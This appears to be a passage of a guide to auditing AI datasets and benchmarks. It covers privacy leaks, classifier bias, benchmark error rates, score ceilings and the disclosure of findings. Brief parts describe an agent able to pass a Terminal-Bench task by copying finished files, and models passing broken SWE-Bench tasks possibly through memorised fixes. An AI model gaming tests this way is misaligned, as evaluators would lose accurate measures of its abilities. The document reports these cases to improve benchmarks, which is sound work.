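DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, has 12.8 billion images with captions. Its makers tried to protect privacy by having the download program blur faces automatically. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million entries). They used software to read text inside the images, then ran Microsoft's Presidio tool to flag possible personal data in that text and the captions. Presidio often mistook random digits for account numbers, so they counted only items that a person had confirmed.

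The auditors found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. They also searched by keyword for résumés and found 3,770 possible ones, of which 3,634 images downloaded successfully. Reviewers kept the 805 that were legible and not obviously fake. They then looked for each person online and counted only the 168 résumés that matched a public profile or news article on at least three details.

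Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 in the full dataset. The random variation in a count of 168 is about √168, or 13, so an ordinary 95% interval would run from about 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues reported a wider interval, 136,000 to 200,000, because they made several such estimates and had to allow for the greater chance that at least one interval would be wrong. Their range is probably too low, since many of the 805 résumés may belong to real people without a public profile.

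To test the face blurring, the auditors ran a second face detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face and the original detector had found none. Reviewers confirmed human faces in 854 of these, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. Scaled up to the full dataset, the estimate is that the program leaves human faces unblurred in 100 to 119 million images. Most of the faces were very small, which makes them harder to identify. But the estimate leaves out any face that both detectors missed.

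Whether this material is unlawful depends on where the people in it and the developer are. Hong and colleagues explain that European data-protection law covers personal data even when it is already public, while California and Oregon exempt much of what people have published about themselves. Each résumé found in a dataset is therefore not necessarily a legal violation. They also argue that someone who posts a résumé to find work hasn't agreed to its use in training AI. To avoid exposing people again, they paraphrased captions and added false details to their published examples.

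### Biased classifiers and lost speech

Every audit above relied on software that makes mistakes, and it can make more of them for some groups than for others. *Into the LAION's Den* cites research in which classifiers labelled tweets in African-American English as abusive at a substantially higher rate. Such errors can lead an auditor who compares groups to make a false accusation.

Suppose that 1% of posts in each of two dialects are hateful, and a classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts in each. It also wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in dialect A and 6% in dialect B. It will flag 2.8% of all posts in A and 6.7% in B, and an auditor who reports the raw flags will conclude that speakers of B are more than twice as hateful. If a developer then deletes the flagged posts, the dataset will lose more than twice as large a share of its posts in B as in A.

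To detect this, the auditor can have speakers of each dialect label a random sample without seeing the classifier's scores, then compare the classifier's false alarm rates across dialects. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) calls for toxicity detectors made for particular communities. Researchers have begun to audit the filters as well as the data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines filters and guardrails for language models, and *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines the program that LAION used to rate how attractive images are.

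Leaving abusive content in a dataset isn't neutral either, because the people it targets have to live with what models learn from it. Birhane and colleagues suggest publishing the raw scores from several detectors, so that someone building a tool for children's stories can filter more strictly than someone building a stock-photo generator. This is better than a single threshold, but the scores still reflect the detectors' biases, so they should be published with error rates for each group.

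### Whether content predicts behaviour

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier version of the LAION comparison, tested an objection developers may raise, that a few bad items among billions make no difference to the finished model. It compared image-recognition models that had the same design but different training datasets. The model trained on the larger dataset associated Black women's faces with the label "criminal" twice as often as the model trained on the smaller one, and Black men's faces five times as often. This is worrying, but it doesn't prove that hateful captions were responsible, because the datasets differed in many other ways.

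In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a much better controlled experiment. They trained the same image generator repeatedly, varying the size of the dataset and the share of unsafe images in it. Each model produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content.

| Unsafe share of about 8 million training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
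|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With 96,000 unsafe images in a dataset of eight million (1.2%), 20.6% of the output was unsafe. With the same 96,000 in a dataset of one million (9.6%), the figure was 26.2%. With ordinary prompts, only about 1% of the output was unsafe, regardless of how much unsafe material was in the training data.

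Training on a dataset with 1.2% unsafe images raised the rate of unsafe outputs by only four percentage points, from the 16.6% produced by a model trained on no flagged images, so Friedrich and colleagues' description of the result as a 17-fold amplification is misleading. The rate was still 13.6% after the removal of every image that any of four classifiers flagged, possibly because a model can combine harmless concepts into a harmful picture. The main experiments used AI-generated training images, and a dataset of real ones with the flagged images removed gave a higher rate, 23.1%. An auditor can therefore say that unsafe data makes a model easier to misuse, but can't work out a model's behaviour from the percentage of unsafe images in its dataset.

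For models that make decisions about people, counting how many members of each group are in the data may be the wrong analysis. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) introduced biases into the training data of seven datasets and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. They removed up to 100% of a disadvantaged group, changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how easily other information, known as proxies, revealed who belonged to the group. Removing people caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Biased labels combined with proxies could do far more harm.

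Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile" that reports a separate measure for each of these problems. For a set of loan records, it could show that the labels understate how often young borrowers repay and that other columns reveal their age. Counting the borrowers in each age group would miss both problems. The profile is still a proof of concept. It was also tested on data with the original labels, and in one of the datasets, COMPAS, an arrest is labeled as reoffending.

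### Auditing tests for stereotypes

Since a dataset can't reveal exactly how a model will behave, the auditor also has to test the model, often with a benchmark for stereotyping. These benchmarks have faults of their own. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four that use pairs of contrasting sentences. Some measure whether a model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, and others whether it uses a stereotype to decide whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers applied the same approach to validity as Jacobs and Wallach, and separated faults in the idea of a stereotype from faults in how the benchmark's makers wrote the sentences. The examples here are invented:

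| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The stereotype isn't meaningful | A sentence says that Norwegians like salmon, which demeans nobody |
| The statement is simply true | "Most of the nurses on this ward are women", on a ward where they are |
| The groups aren't comparable | One sentence is about Norwegians and the other about Muslims |
| More than one thing changes | The second sentence changes both the person's group and their job |
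| The group is only implied | A first name stands in for a religion |
| The wording differs in quality | One sentence has a grammatical error, so a model prefers the other |

The first two faults are in the idea and the other four are in the writing. Either kind can make a fair model look biased or a biased one look fair. Suppose a benchmark has 200 pairs, and an unbiased model should prefer the stereotyped sentence in half of them. In 60 pairs, the other sentence is ungrammatical, so the model always chooses the stereotyped one. It also chooses the stereotyped sentence in half of the remaining 140 pairs, which brings its total to 130 out of 200, or 65%. An auditor who reads the pairs and removes those 60 will get 70 out of 140, or 50%.

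## Estimating error rates and checking the audit itself

Audits flag some sound items and miss some faulty ones. Removing 60 ungrammatical pairs from a stereotype benchmark, for example, fixes it only if those 60 were faulty and the rest were sound. To say how much of a benchmark is faulty, an auditor has to estimate how common both kinds of error are and check the audit itself for mistakes.

### From flags to an error rate

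The calculation needs three numbers. The first is f, the share of items with a flag. The second is p, the precision of the flags, meaning the share of them that are real defects. The third is m, the share of unflagged items that are faulty anyway. The overall error rate, or prevalence, is:

prevalence = f × p + (1 − f) × m

For their method based on item response theory, Land and Bikel reported a p of 81% and an m of 3%. Suppose an auditor gets the same percentages on a benchmark of 1,000 items and flags 10% of them:

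| Group | Items | Share faulty | Faulty items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 81% | 81 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 3% | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.8% | 108 |

The error rate is 10.8%. The flags missed 27 of the 108 faulty items, so their recall, the share of real defects they caught, is 75%. An auditor who counted only the confirmed flags would report an error rate of 8.1%.

In this example, an error of one percentage point in m changes the overall error rate by 0.9 points, while the same error in p changes it by only 0.1. If m came from a random sample of 100 unflagged items, three of them faulty, its 95% interval would run from 0.6% to 8.5%. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 8.7% to 15.8%. The auditor should therefore check more unflagged items, even though auditors like to spend their time on flagged ones, where most checks find a fault.

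*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) applies this approach to 508 text-to-SQL questions, in which a model turns an ordinary question into a database query. The audit checked all 73 flagged questions and 40 random ones from each of two other groups. In the first group, of 130 questions, the grader had rejected some answers but nobody had blamed the answer key. In the second, of 305 questions, the grader had never rejected an answer, but three of the 40 sampled questions had a defective key. Weighting the groups by size gave an error rate of 17.5%.

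At that rate, about 89 questions are defective, including about 23 in the group that had looked entirely sound. The 95% interval for that group is 1.6% to 20.4%, or 5 to 62 questions, so the overall figure of 17.5% is much less certain than it looks.

An auditor who knows the recall can use it in place of m:

prevalence = f × p ÷ recall

This works badly when recall is estimated from only a few known faults. Song and Park compared their signals with expert labels on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which the experts had marked as flawed. Each signal caught between two and four of the nine. For a signal that caught two, the 95% interval for recall runs from 3% to 60%, so the estimated error rate can vary by a factor of about 20.

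Precision measured on one benchmark may also be wrong for another. Suppose a method flags 90% of faulty items and 5% of sound ones. If half the items in a benchmark are faulty, 95% of the flags will be right. If only 5% are faulty, 49% of the flags will be right, because there are many more sound items to flag by mistake. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, confirmed a wrong key for only 23.8% of the flags it checked. Applying Land and Bikel's 81% to those flags would have overstated the number of wrong keys more than threefold.

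### Why targeted samples mislead

The audit chose the cybersecurity questions because models disagreed on them, so the 23.8% is not an error rate for those benchmarks either. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how much such a choice can distort the result. The study used 66 image classifiers and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice since its release. All 66 classifiers got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images.

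Guo links the two rates with a formula:

θ = π × c ÷ f

Here θ is the error rate in the targeted sample, π is the rate in the whole benchmark, f is the sample's share of all items, and c is the share of all wrong labels that ended up in the sample. The 1,892 images are 3.8% of the total, so c is about 21%. Nearly four-fifths of the wrong labels were therefore on images that at least one classifier had "correctly" identified. An auditor with only the targeted sample would know θ and f but not c, and could conclude only that at least 2.3% of all labels are wrong (61% × 3.8%).

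The same limit applies to OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Its reviewers never examined 445 of the tasks. If one in ten of those were also broken, the total would be 33% by the agent review's count and 40% by the engineers' count.

Benchmark makers also run into this problem when they make a test harder by keeping only the items that models fail. In Guo's data, each time a stricter rule halved the number of images kept, the error rate among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. But in ImageNet-A, another benchmark of images that a model failed, the error rate was 10% according to one annotator's labels, no higher than ImageNet's own. An auditor therefore still has to sample the benchmark in question.

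A random sample avoids this bias. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) checked 200 random questions from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, and found that 68 of the answer keys (34%) were wrong. The sampling error is about seven percentage points either way, so the result is consistent with the 37% that the paper's automated method estimated for the whole development set. The paper also cites earlier audits of BIRD that found error rates of 7% and 50%, and attributes the spread to differences in method and in the definition of an error. A confidence interval doesn't account for those differences. Even on ImageNet, the two relabellings found different shares of wrong labels, 11.1% and 15.7%.

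### Ceilings on scores

An auditor can also use the number of faulty items to check whether a reported score is plausible. About 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are known to be faulty. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 418 ÷ 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of OpenAI's audit was 80.9%, which left little room for improvement. A model that scores above 83.6% must have passed some of the 82, perhaps because it had memorised the fixes or because reviewers were wrong about a few tasks.

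On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score is already above the ceiling. A pass rate of 80.3% on 731 tasks is about 587 passes, which is more than the number of tasks left after subtracting the broken ones:

| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Remaining tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Passes by the best model | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Possible score on the remaining tasks | 73–100% | 70–100% |

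The model passed at least 56 broken tasks if the agent review was right, or 105 if the engineers were. These minimums assume it passed every task that wasn't broken. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes because they let incomplete solutions through, but they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks according to the agent review and 69 according to the engineers. That leaves at least 26 or 36 passes, respectively, on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder to pass, or at least no easier. The model may have guessed the missing requirement or seen the fix before, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

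The last row of the table is the most useful to someone buying a model. With only the totals, the buyer can't tell whether the model solves nearly all the sound tasks or fails more than a quarter of them. The auditor should ask the developer which tasks the model passed.

### Models and reviewers that make the same mistakes

Many audits treat it as evidence of a wrong answer key when several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with four models that each answer correctly 65% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four are wrong and agree on the same answer is at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5%. If they always made identical mistakes, the chance would be 35%.

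Real models are somewhere in between. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* measured this with three models on questions about images. When two models were both marked wrong, they had chosen the same option in 64–74% of cases. Shuffling the questions to break any connection between the answers reduced the figure to 26–27%. Some of the shared answers were probably right and the keys wrong, so the comparison overstates how often the models make the same mistake. Still, an auditor shouldn't count agreement among three models as three independent pieces of evidence, even if the models come from different companies.

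An AI model that reviews the flags can also be wrong. Guo had two vision-language models judge the ImageNet-A labels, and they found errors in only 4.0% of them, while the human annotator, who worked without seeing the labels, found errors in 10%.

Human reviewers miss faults too. The BIRD team published a corrected version in November 2025, after a review led by five PhD students and industry engineers. It still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues found in their random sample. The team may have seen some of these and not considered them errors, but that seems unlikely to explain all 47.

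When two reviews disagree, the auditor can report the range. Both reviews of SWE-Bench Pro covered the same 286 flagged tasks, so they must have agreed that at least 163 were broken (200 + 249 − 286). This is 22% of the benchmark and the safest minimum to quote. OpenAI doesn't mention including any unflagged tasks as controls, so nobody can calculate how often the reviewers would have called a sound task broken.

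### Bugs in the audit's own software

Audit software can produce a wrong result that looks normal. An early version of the image-question audit replaced some of the models' missing answers with the answer key, which made the models appear to agree with the key. After the researchers fixed this error, the number of questions on which every model contradicted the key rose elevenfold.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the bugs in their own audit of five safety benchmarks with two small language models. They were testing construct validity by editing questions. A change of wording or format should barely affect the score, while a change of meaning should affect it if the benchmark is designed that way. Their main statistic was:

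ratio = effect of changing the meaning ÷ effect of changing the wording or format

The ratio divides the effect of changing the meaning by the larger of the wording and format effects, with a minimum denominator of 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero. If changing the meaning shifts the score by 0.10 and changing the wording shifts it by 0.05, the ratio is 2. If a bug stops the wording and format edits from reaching the model, the denominator falls to 0.01 and the ratio rises to 10. The benchmark then looks five times better, and readers couldn't detect the bug from the published result.

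They group the failures into five types:

| Failure | Example or effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The edit does nothing | The scorer ignored a change to the answer labels on every TruthfulQA and BBQ question | Compare the exact text that the model receives before and after the edit |
| The program misreads answers | It could read only 44% of one model's TruthfulQA answers and marked the rest wrong | Report the share of answers it could read |
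| The scoring departs from the benchmark's own rules | A loader treated the stereotyped sentence in CrowS-Pairs as the correct answer | Use the makers' scorer, and inspect the raw output after every repair |
| The error calculation separates each question from its edited version | The uncertainty looks larger than it is | Resample each question together with its edits |
| The statistic doesn't suit the benchmark | A fair model should give the same answer on BBQ when the group changes, but the ratio treats this as a weakness | State in advance whether the score should change |

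The auditors introduced one scoring bug while fixing another fault. The new code checked only the most probable next words, so it sometimes missed the words it was supposed to score, and the measured effect of the edits fell to exactly zero. They noticed the bug only because they read the underlying probabilities after rerunning the audit.

Li and colleagues therefore propose a gate of six checks that a result must pass before anyone treats it as confirmed:

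1. The edits reach the scorer, and the program can read the answers.
2. The model performs above a baseline.
3. The effect of the wording and format edits is large enough to divide by.
4. The error calculation keeps each question with its edits.
5. The report states whether a change of meaning should change the answer.
6. Someone has inspected the scorer's output for each result and tested the repairs.

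None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed, and none could have, because they had proposed the last two checks but not yet implemented them. Two combinations failed one of the numerical checks, and three others used a scorer that nobody had validated. This small case study of one team's code is good evidence that such bugs occur, but it doesn't show how common they are.

Auditors can also plant faults to test the audit. The pharmacist could copy DoseCheck, change 20 correct keys at random and run the audit on the copy. If it flags only 12 of them, its recall for that kind of error is about 60%. Li and colleagues note that this test is limited to faults the auditor has already thought of. A method that finds mistyped numbers may still miss an ambiguous question.

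### Whether faults change rankings

A benchmark can have a high error rate and still put models in the right order. If e is the share of faulty items, the gap between two models' scores is:

gap = (1 − e) × gap on sound items + e × gap on faulty items

If both models pass faulty items equally often, the second term is zero, and the faults shrink the gap slightly but can't reverse it. On DoseCheck, the second term is the whole gap, because Models A and B each pass 169 of the 194 sound items. Removing the six items with wrong keys would produce a tie, while correcting the keys would put B ahead, so auditors should say whether they removed or corrected faulty items.

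The formula also suggests a quick test of whether one model's lead over another would survive an audit. Removing k items can change the gap between two models by at most k items, and correcting them can change it by at most 2k. With six faulty keys, a lead of more than 12 items on DoseCheck would survive any correction. That threshold assumes the worst case, and much smaller leads would usually survive too.

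According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. He argues that model rankings are more reliable than scores. A test can be wrong about how often each model succeeds and still identify the better one, which is often all a researcher needs to know.

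FrontierMath is the best recent example in Hardt's favour. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of its problems, which raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Close competitors may still have changed places.

The medical audit in *From Small to Large* also found that removing 125 questions with doubtful answer keys didn't change the ranking of its twelve models. But all twelve had failed 65 of those questions, so removing those 65 couldn't have changed the ranking. Only the other 60, about 2% of all the questions, could have changed it.

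Wang and colleagues found larger shifts when they recalculated two public leaderboards after removing every task in which Auto Benchmark Audit had found a major or minor fault. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places, but one system rose from 15th to 7th and another fell from 5th to 13th. On Terminal-Bench 2, the top system kept its place, but one system rose from 11th to 4th and another fell from 5th to 12th.

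These moves are less dramatic than they look because scores on the revised SWE-bench Verified leaderboard are so close. Less than one percentage point separates 4th place from 15th, so a handful of tasks can move a system several places. When Wang and colleagues removed only the tasks with major faults, most systems moved by two places or fewer. Removing sound tasks at random would also change the rankings, and an auditor needs to compare the two sets of changes to know how much of the movement the faults caused.

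Even that comparison wouldn't be conclusive. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses an audit in which removing badly written questions changed rankings more than random removal did, but points out that the removed questions may also have differed in subject or difficulty. Repairing the questions and rerunning every model would give better evidence, because the benchmark would still cover the same material. FrontierMath therefore offers stronger evidence than the two recalculated leaderboards, since Epoch AI repaired most of the faulty problems and removed only a few.

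Correcting a benchmark can still change model rankings considerably. Stanford University reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place on one benchmark after it was revised. On ImageNet-Hard, however, rescoring with corrected labels moved the top ten models by no more than two places, even though about a third of the images had no correct label.

Hardt's argument therefore holds fairly well for models that are far apart in score and poorly for close competitors. Zhou and colleagues estimate that two systems on BIRD must differ by more than about five percentage points before anyone can reliably tell which is better. The leading systems there are only one to three points apart, and the first can't be reliably distinguished from the next 20. The hospital's two models are also just two points apart, so it should have the six keys corrected and the responses marked again before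 treating either model as better.

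## What happens after audit findings are published

The hospital can't correct the six DoseCheck keys because the university group controls the benchmark. Model A's developer controls the advertisement that quotes 87%. The pharmacist who found the errors has to get the group or the developer to act, and how the pharmacist releases the finding affects how likely they are to do so.

### Choices in releasing a finding

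Auditors of benchmarks and datasets can follow much the same process that security researchers call coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows a fixed time for a response, and then publishes.

Private notice is useful mainly because auditors make mistakes. The university group may know, for instance, that one of the six "wrong" keys follows a newer edition of the formulary. Private notice can also protect people whom publication would expose. But a hostile company can use the time to prepare a denial or a lawsuit, so the pharmacist might reasonably contact the university group first.

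A deadline keeps the private stage from dragging on. The time allowed should depend on how long the repair takes and who is at risk in the meantime. Two weeks is generous for correcting six answer keys, but a developer that has to retrain a model needs months. If the hospital is about to sign a contract, the pharmacist should tell it about the findings immediately.

Auditors still need to publish after a quick repair, because other people have copied the data or quoted the scores. Deciding whether to name the developer is harder. If the pharmacist writes only that "one leading model" benefited from wrong answer keys, every developer can assume it was someone else's. Naming several competitors adds commercial pressure, since each can see how the others did. But naming developers also makes retaliation more likely, and it is unfair to name one if the auditor tested only its product out of many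 with the same fault.

Proposing a fix saves the maker work and makes a refusal harder to explain. For DoseCheck, the auditor would send the corrected keys with the calculations. A repeat audit then shows whether the fix worked, and the auditor should announce this second audit in advance so that the developer expects it.

### Gender Shades

The best-documented case of this approach is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software that labels a photographed face as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which runs Face++. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing face benchmarks, so the researchers built their own from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries because they have many women in parliament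 and, between them, a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist gave the definitive skin-type labels on a six-point scale, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker".

In the first test, in April and May 2017, the products labelled between 87.9% and 93.7% of all the faces correctly. The errors were very unevenly distributed:

| Product, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
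|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The European photographs tended to be sharper, which could have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African photographs separately. These were consistent in quality and included both skin types. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women.

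On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent the three companies a version of the paper that didn't name them. The results became public with the companies' names 52 days later, first in a New York Times article and then in a video and a website for people who wouldn't read the paper. The lead author also presented IBM's results for its updated product alongside the original ones.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. By then, all three of the original companies had released new versions.

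| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Neither Amazon nor Kairos made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Their 2018 results were much closer to the named companies' results before the audit than after it.

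### Whether naming caused the improvement

The timing suggests that the audit had an effect, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The companies also improved most on the group the audit had highlighted, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they already made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos can't settle the question, since nobody had tested their products in 2017. They might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The comparison also covers only two companies, and Raji and Buolamwini didn't choose them at random. They picked Amazon after learning that it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, which means the audit had somewhat influenced Kairos without naming it.

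Even if the audit caused all of the improvement, naming the companies was only one part of the audit. The companies also received a private warning, got bad press and saw their competitors' results. To isolate the effect of naming, an auditor could test 20 companies, warn all of them privately, publicly name ten at random and then retest all 20.

The follow-up also showed why an outsider should do the repeat audit. IBM replicated the test itself and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. An auditor should publish the scoring rule with the first result so that both sides use it in the repeat audit.

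A good result on the repeat audit may not extend to other tasks. A later NIST study tested 189 face-recognition programs on deciding whether two photographs show the same person, a different task from guessing gender. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. Fixes can also create new problems. To make its training data more varied, IBM built a dataset from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to be included.

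### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

A dataset's makers can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, whereas a company can replace a faulty product on its own servers. After Prabhu and Birhane's audit, the makers of Tiny Images apologised and took it offline permanently. In a statement published by The Next Web (2020), they explained that even checking every image by hand wouldn't guarantee finding all the offensive ones. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 million tiny images data set* reported that they also asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

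That request was important, although nobody could enforce it. Some derived datasets didn't have the original fault. CIFAR-10, a popular image benchmark, takes its pictures from Tiny Images but has its own labels, so it didn't inherit the slurs. An auditor should check each derived dataset before recommending against its use.

LAION removed LAION-5B from distribution in December 2023, after the Stanford researchers found links to suspected abuse images, and released a version without the identified links in 2024. LAION could do this because the auditors could list the entries to remove, which nobody could do for Tiny Images. A replacement gives researchers less reason to keep using an old copy, but it doesn't change models that developers have already trained on the original.

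Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured what happens after a dataset is withdrawn. They analysed 946 papers citing three datasets of faces or people. Two of the datasets had been withdrawn by their makers in 2019: MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC, video of people on the Duke University campus.

Researchers kept using the MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC datasets after they were withdrawn in 2019. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng and colleagues found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the takedown, many of them at leading conferences. They later sampled about a fifth of the relevant papers and, among those published in 2020, counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or something derived from it, and 73 for DukeMTMC. This suggests roughly 270 and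 365 uses that year across all the relevant papers. Peng and colleagues consider their counts lower bounds because they couldn't find every derived dataset.

Most of this use was through derivatives. The original DukeMTMC was no longer available, but its images were still available in two derived datasets. MS-Celeb-1M remained available on two archive sites and in five derived datasets, and 20 GitHub repositories still hosted models trained on it. A developer who downloads one of these models may never learn that the dataset existed.

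The withdrawals were also unclear. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", which gave people with copies no reason to stop using them. One of DukeMTMC's makers apologised for breaking the university's research-ethics rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. Taking down the MS-Celeb-1M website also removed the licence, which had prohibited redistribution. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset, but only three repeated its restriction to non-commercial research.

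After a withdrawal, dataset makers should therefore keep a page online that gives the reason, the licence and the known derivatives, and plainly states that the data should not be used. Conference organisers can then ask authors whether they have used anything on the list. Peng and colleagues similarly want makers, users and conferences to share responsibility throughout a dataset's life.

Deleting every copy of a dataset may leave researchers without the data they need to investigate products that companies have already built on it. A restricted archive would keep the data available for such investigations, though it would be unsuitable for material that is illegal to possess.

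### Benchmarks corrected, retired or left alone

Benchmarks are easier to repair than photograph collections because an auditor can usually identify the faulty items and suggest replacements. Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath and kept the old one. OpenAI instead stopped using SWE-bench Verified and told others to do the same. Retiring a benchmark makes sense when contamination is the main fault, since correcting a benchmark doesn't undo a model's training on it. When the main fault is wrong answers in the key, retiring the benchmark needlessly discards the sound items.

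Many benchmark makers do neither. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a "publish-and-forget" approach that its researchers have been trying to change. Sanmi Koyejo, who led the work, called the reaction "mixed". Most benchmark makers agreed that measurements should be more reliable but were often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement, probably because academic researchers get credit for a new benchmark and very little for correcting an old one.

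In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Gabor proposes handling benchmarks like open-source software, where anyone can report a fault and maintainers release small numbered updates. Most new benchmark versions add tasks. Gabor would prefer a "Terminal-Bench 2.1" that only fixes known faults in version 2, so that evaluators only have to rerun models on the tasks that changed.

Gabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how well the tests covered each task in Terminal-Bench 2. It gave low ratings to 15 tasks. Gabor rejected two of these ratings, lacked the expertise to judge three, and confirmed ten. In one task, an agent had to recover lost changes to a website and merge them back in. The finished files were already in a folder that the agent could read, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so an agent could pass by copying them. The benchmark's makers had spent an average of three hours on human review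 per task, which suggests that even careful makers need a way to issue corrections.

A benchmark maintainer replied that Gabor underestimates the difficulty. Complex agent tests are slow to run, and developers often withdraw old models, so nobody can test them on the new version. The maintainer also argued that people use a benchmark because it stays the same.

This is a serious objection to changing a benchmark every week, but it doesn't justify leaving known errors in place. Benchmark makers can collect corrections, release them once or twice a year, and keep the old version available. They can also publish every model's score on the unchanged items, which allows comparisons with models that no longer exist.

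### Which audits lead to consequences

Published findings succeed more often in some settings than in others. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with the work of journalists, campaigners, regulators, lawyers and consultants. They describe these cases, among others:

| Auditor | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | An algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients | Its operators stopped using it |
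| American Civil Liberties Union | Automated cuts to disability support in Idaho | A court stopped the cuts |
| Foxglove, a non-profit law firm | The algorithm that set A-level exam grades in England | The exams regulator reversed its use |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | TikTok's use of children's data | A fine of £12.7 million |
| ORCAA, a consultancy hired by the audited company | HireVue's tools for assessing job applicants | HireVue dropped facial analysis, but only after a formal complaint to a US regulator |

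Birhane and colleagues judge that journalists had the most impact. They found the effects of academic audits often unclear, although Gender Shades and the audit of Tiny Images were exceptions. They conclude that the choice of target and the auditor's goals usually matter more than the technical details of the evaluation. Naming a specific target and asking for a specific response helps because it gives the developer a definite request to accept or refuse. Academic data audits rarely do this. Only 9% of their abstracts mentioned accountability, while 39.1% mentioned bias.

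The ranking of auditors is less certain than this advice. Outside academia, Birhane and colleagues examined a few prominent organisations, including the news outlets ProPublica and The Markup, whose successes are well known, but their academic sample included hundreds of ordinary papers. A fair comparison would also include journalists' investigations that had no effect. Academic audits can also take years to influence anyone, so a review may count them as failures too early.

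Legal powers also explain part of the difference. A regulator can demand documents and impose a fine, and campaigners can ask a court for an order. But a researcher with no legal protection may have to rely on publicity.

An audit can reduce accountability if it reassures people without examining much, a practice known as audit-washing. HireVue, for example, commissioned its own audit and set the scope, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) discusses audit-washing and argues that auditors should explain why and how they are assessing a system and what they hope to achieve.

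If the pharmacist reports only that "DoseCheck contains errors", nobody has to do anything about it. It would be better to ask the university group to correct six listed answer keys and re-mark both models by 1 March, and to ask Model A's developer to stop advertising its 87% score.

### What the audit report should contain

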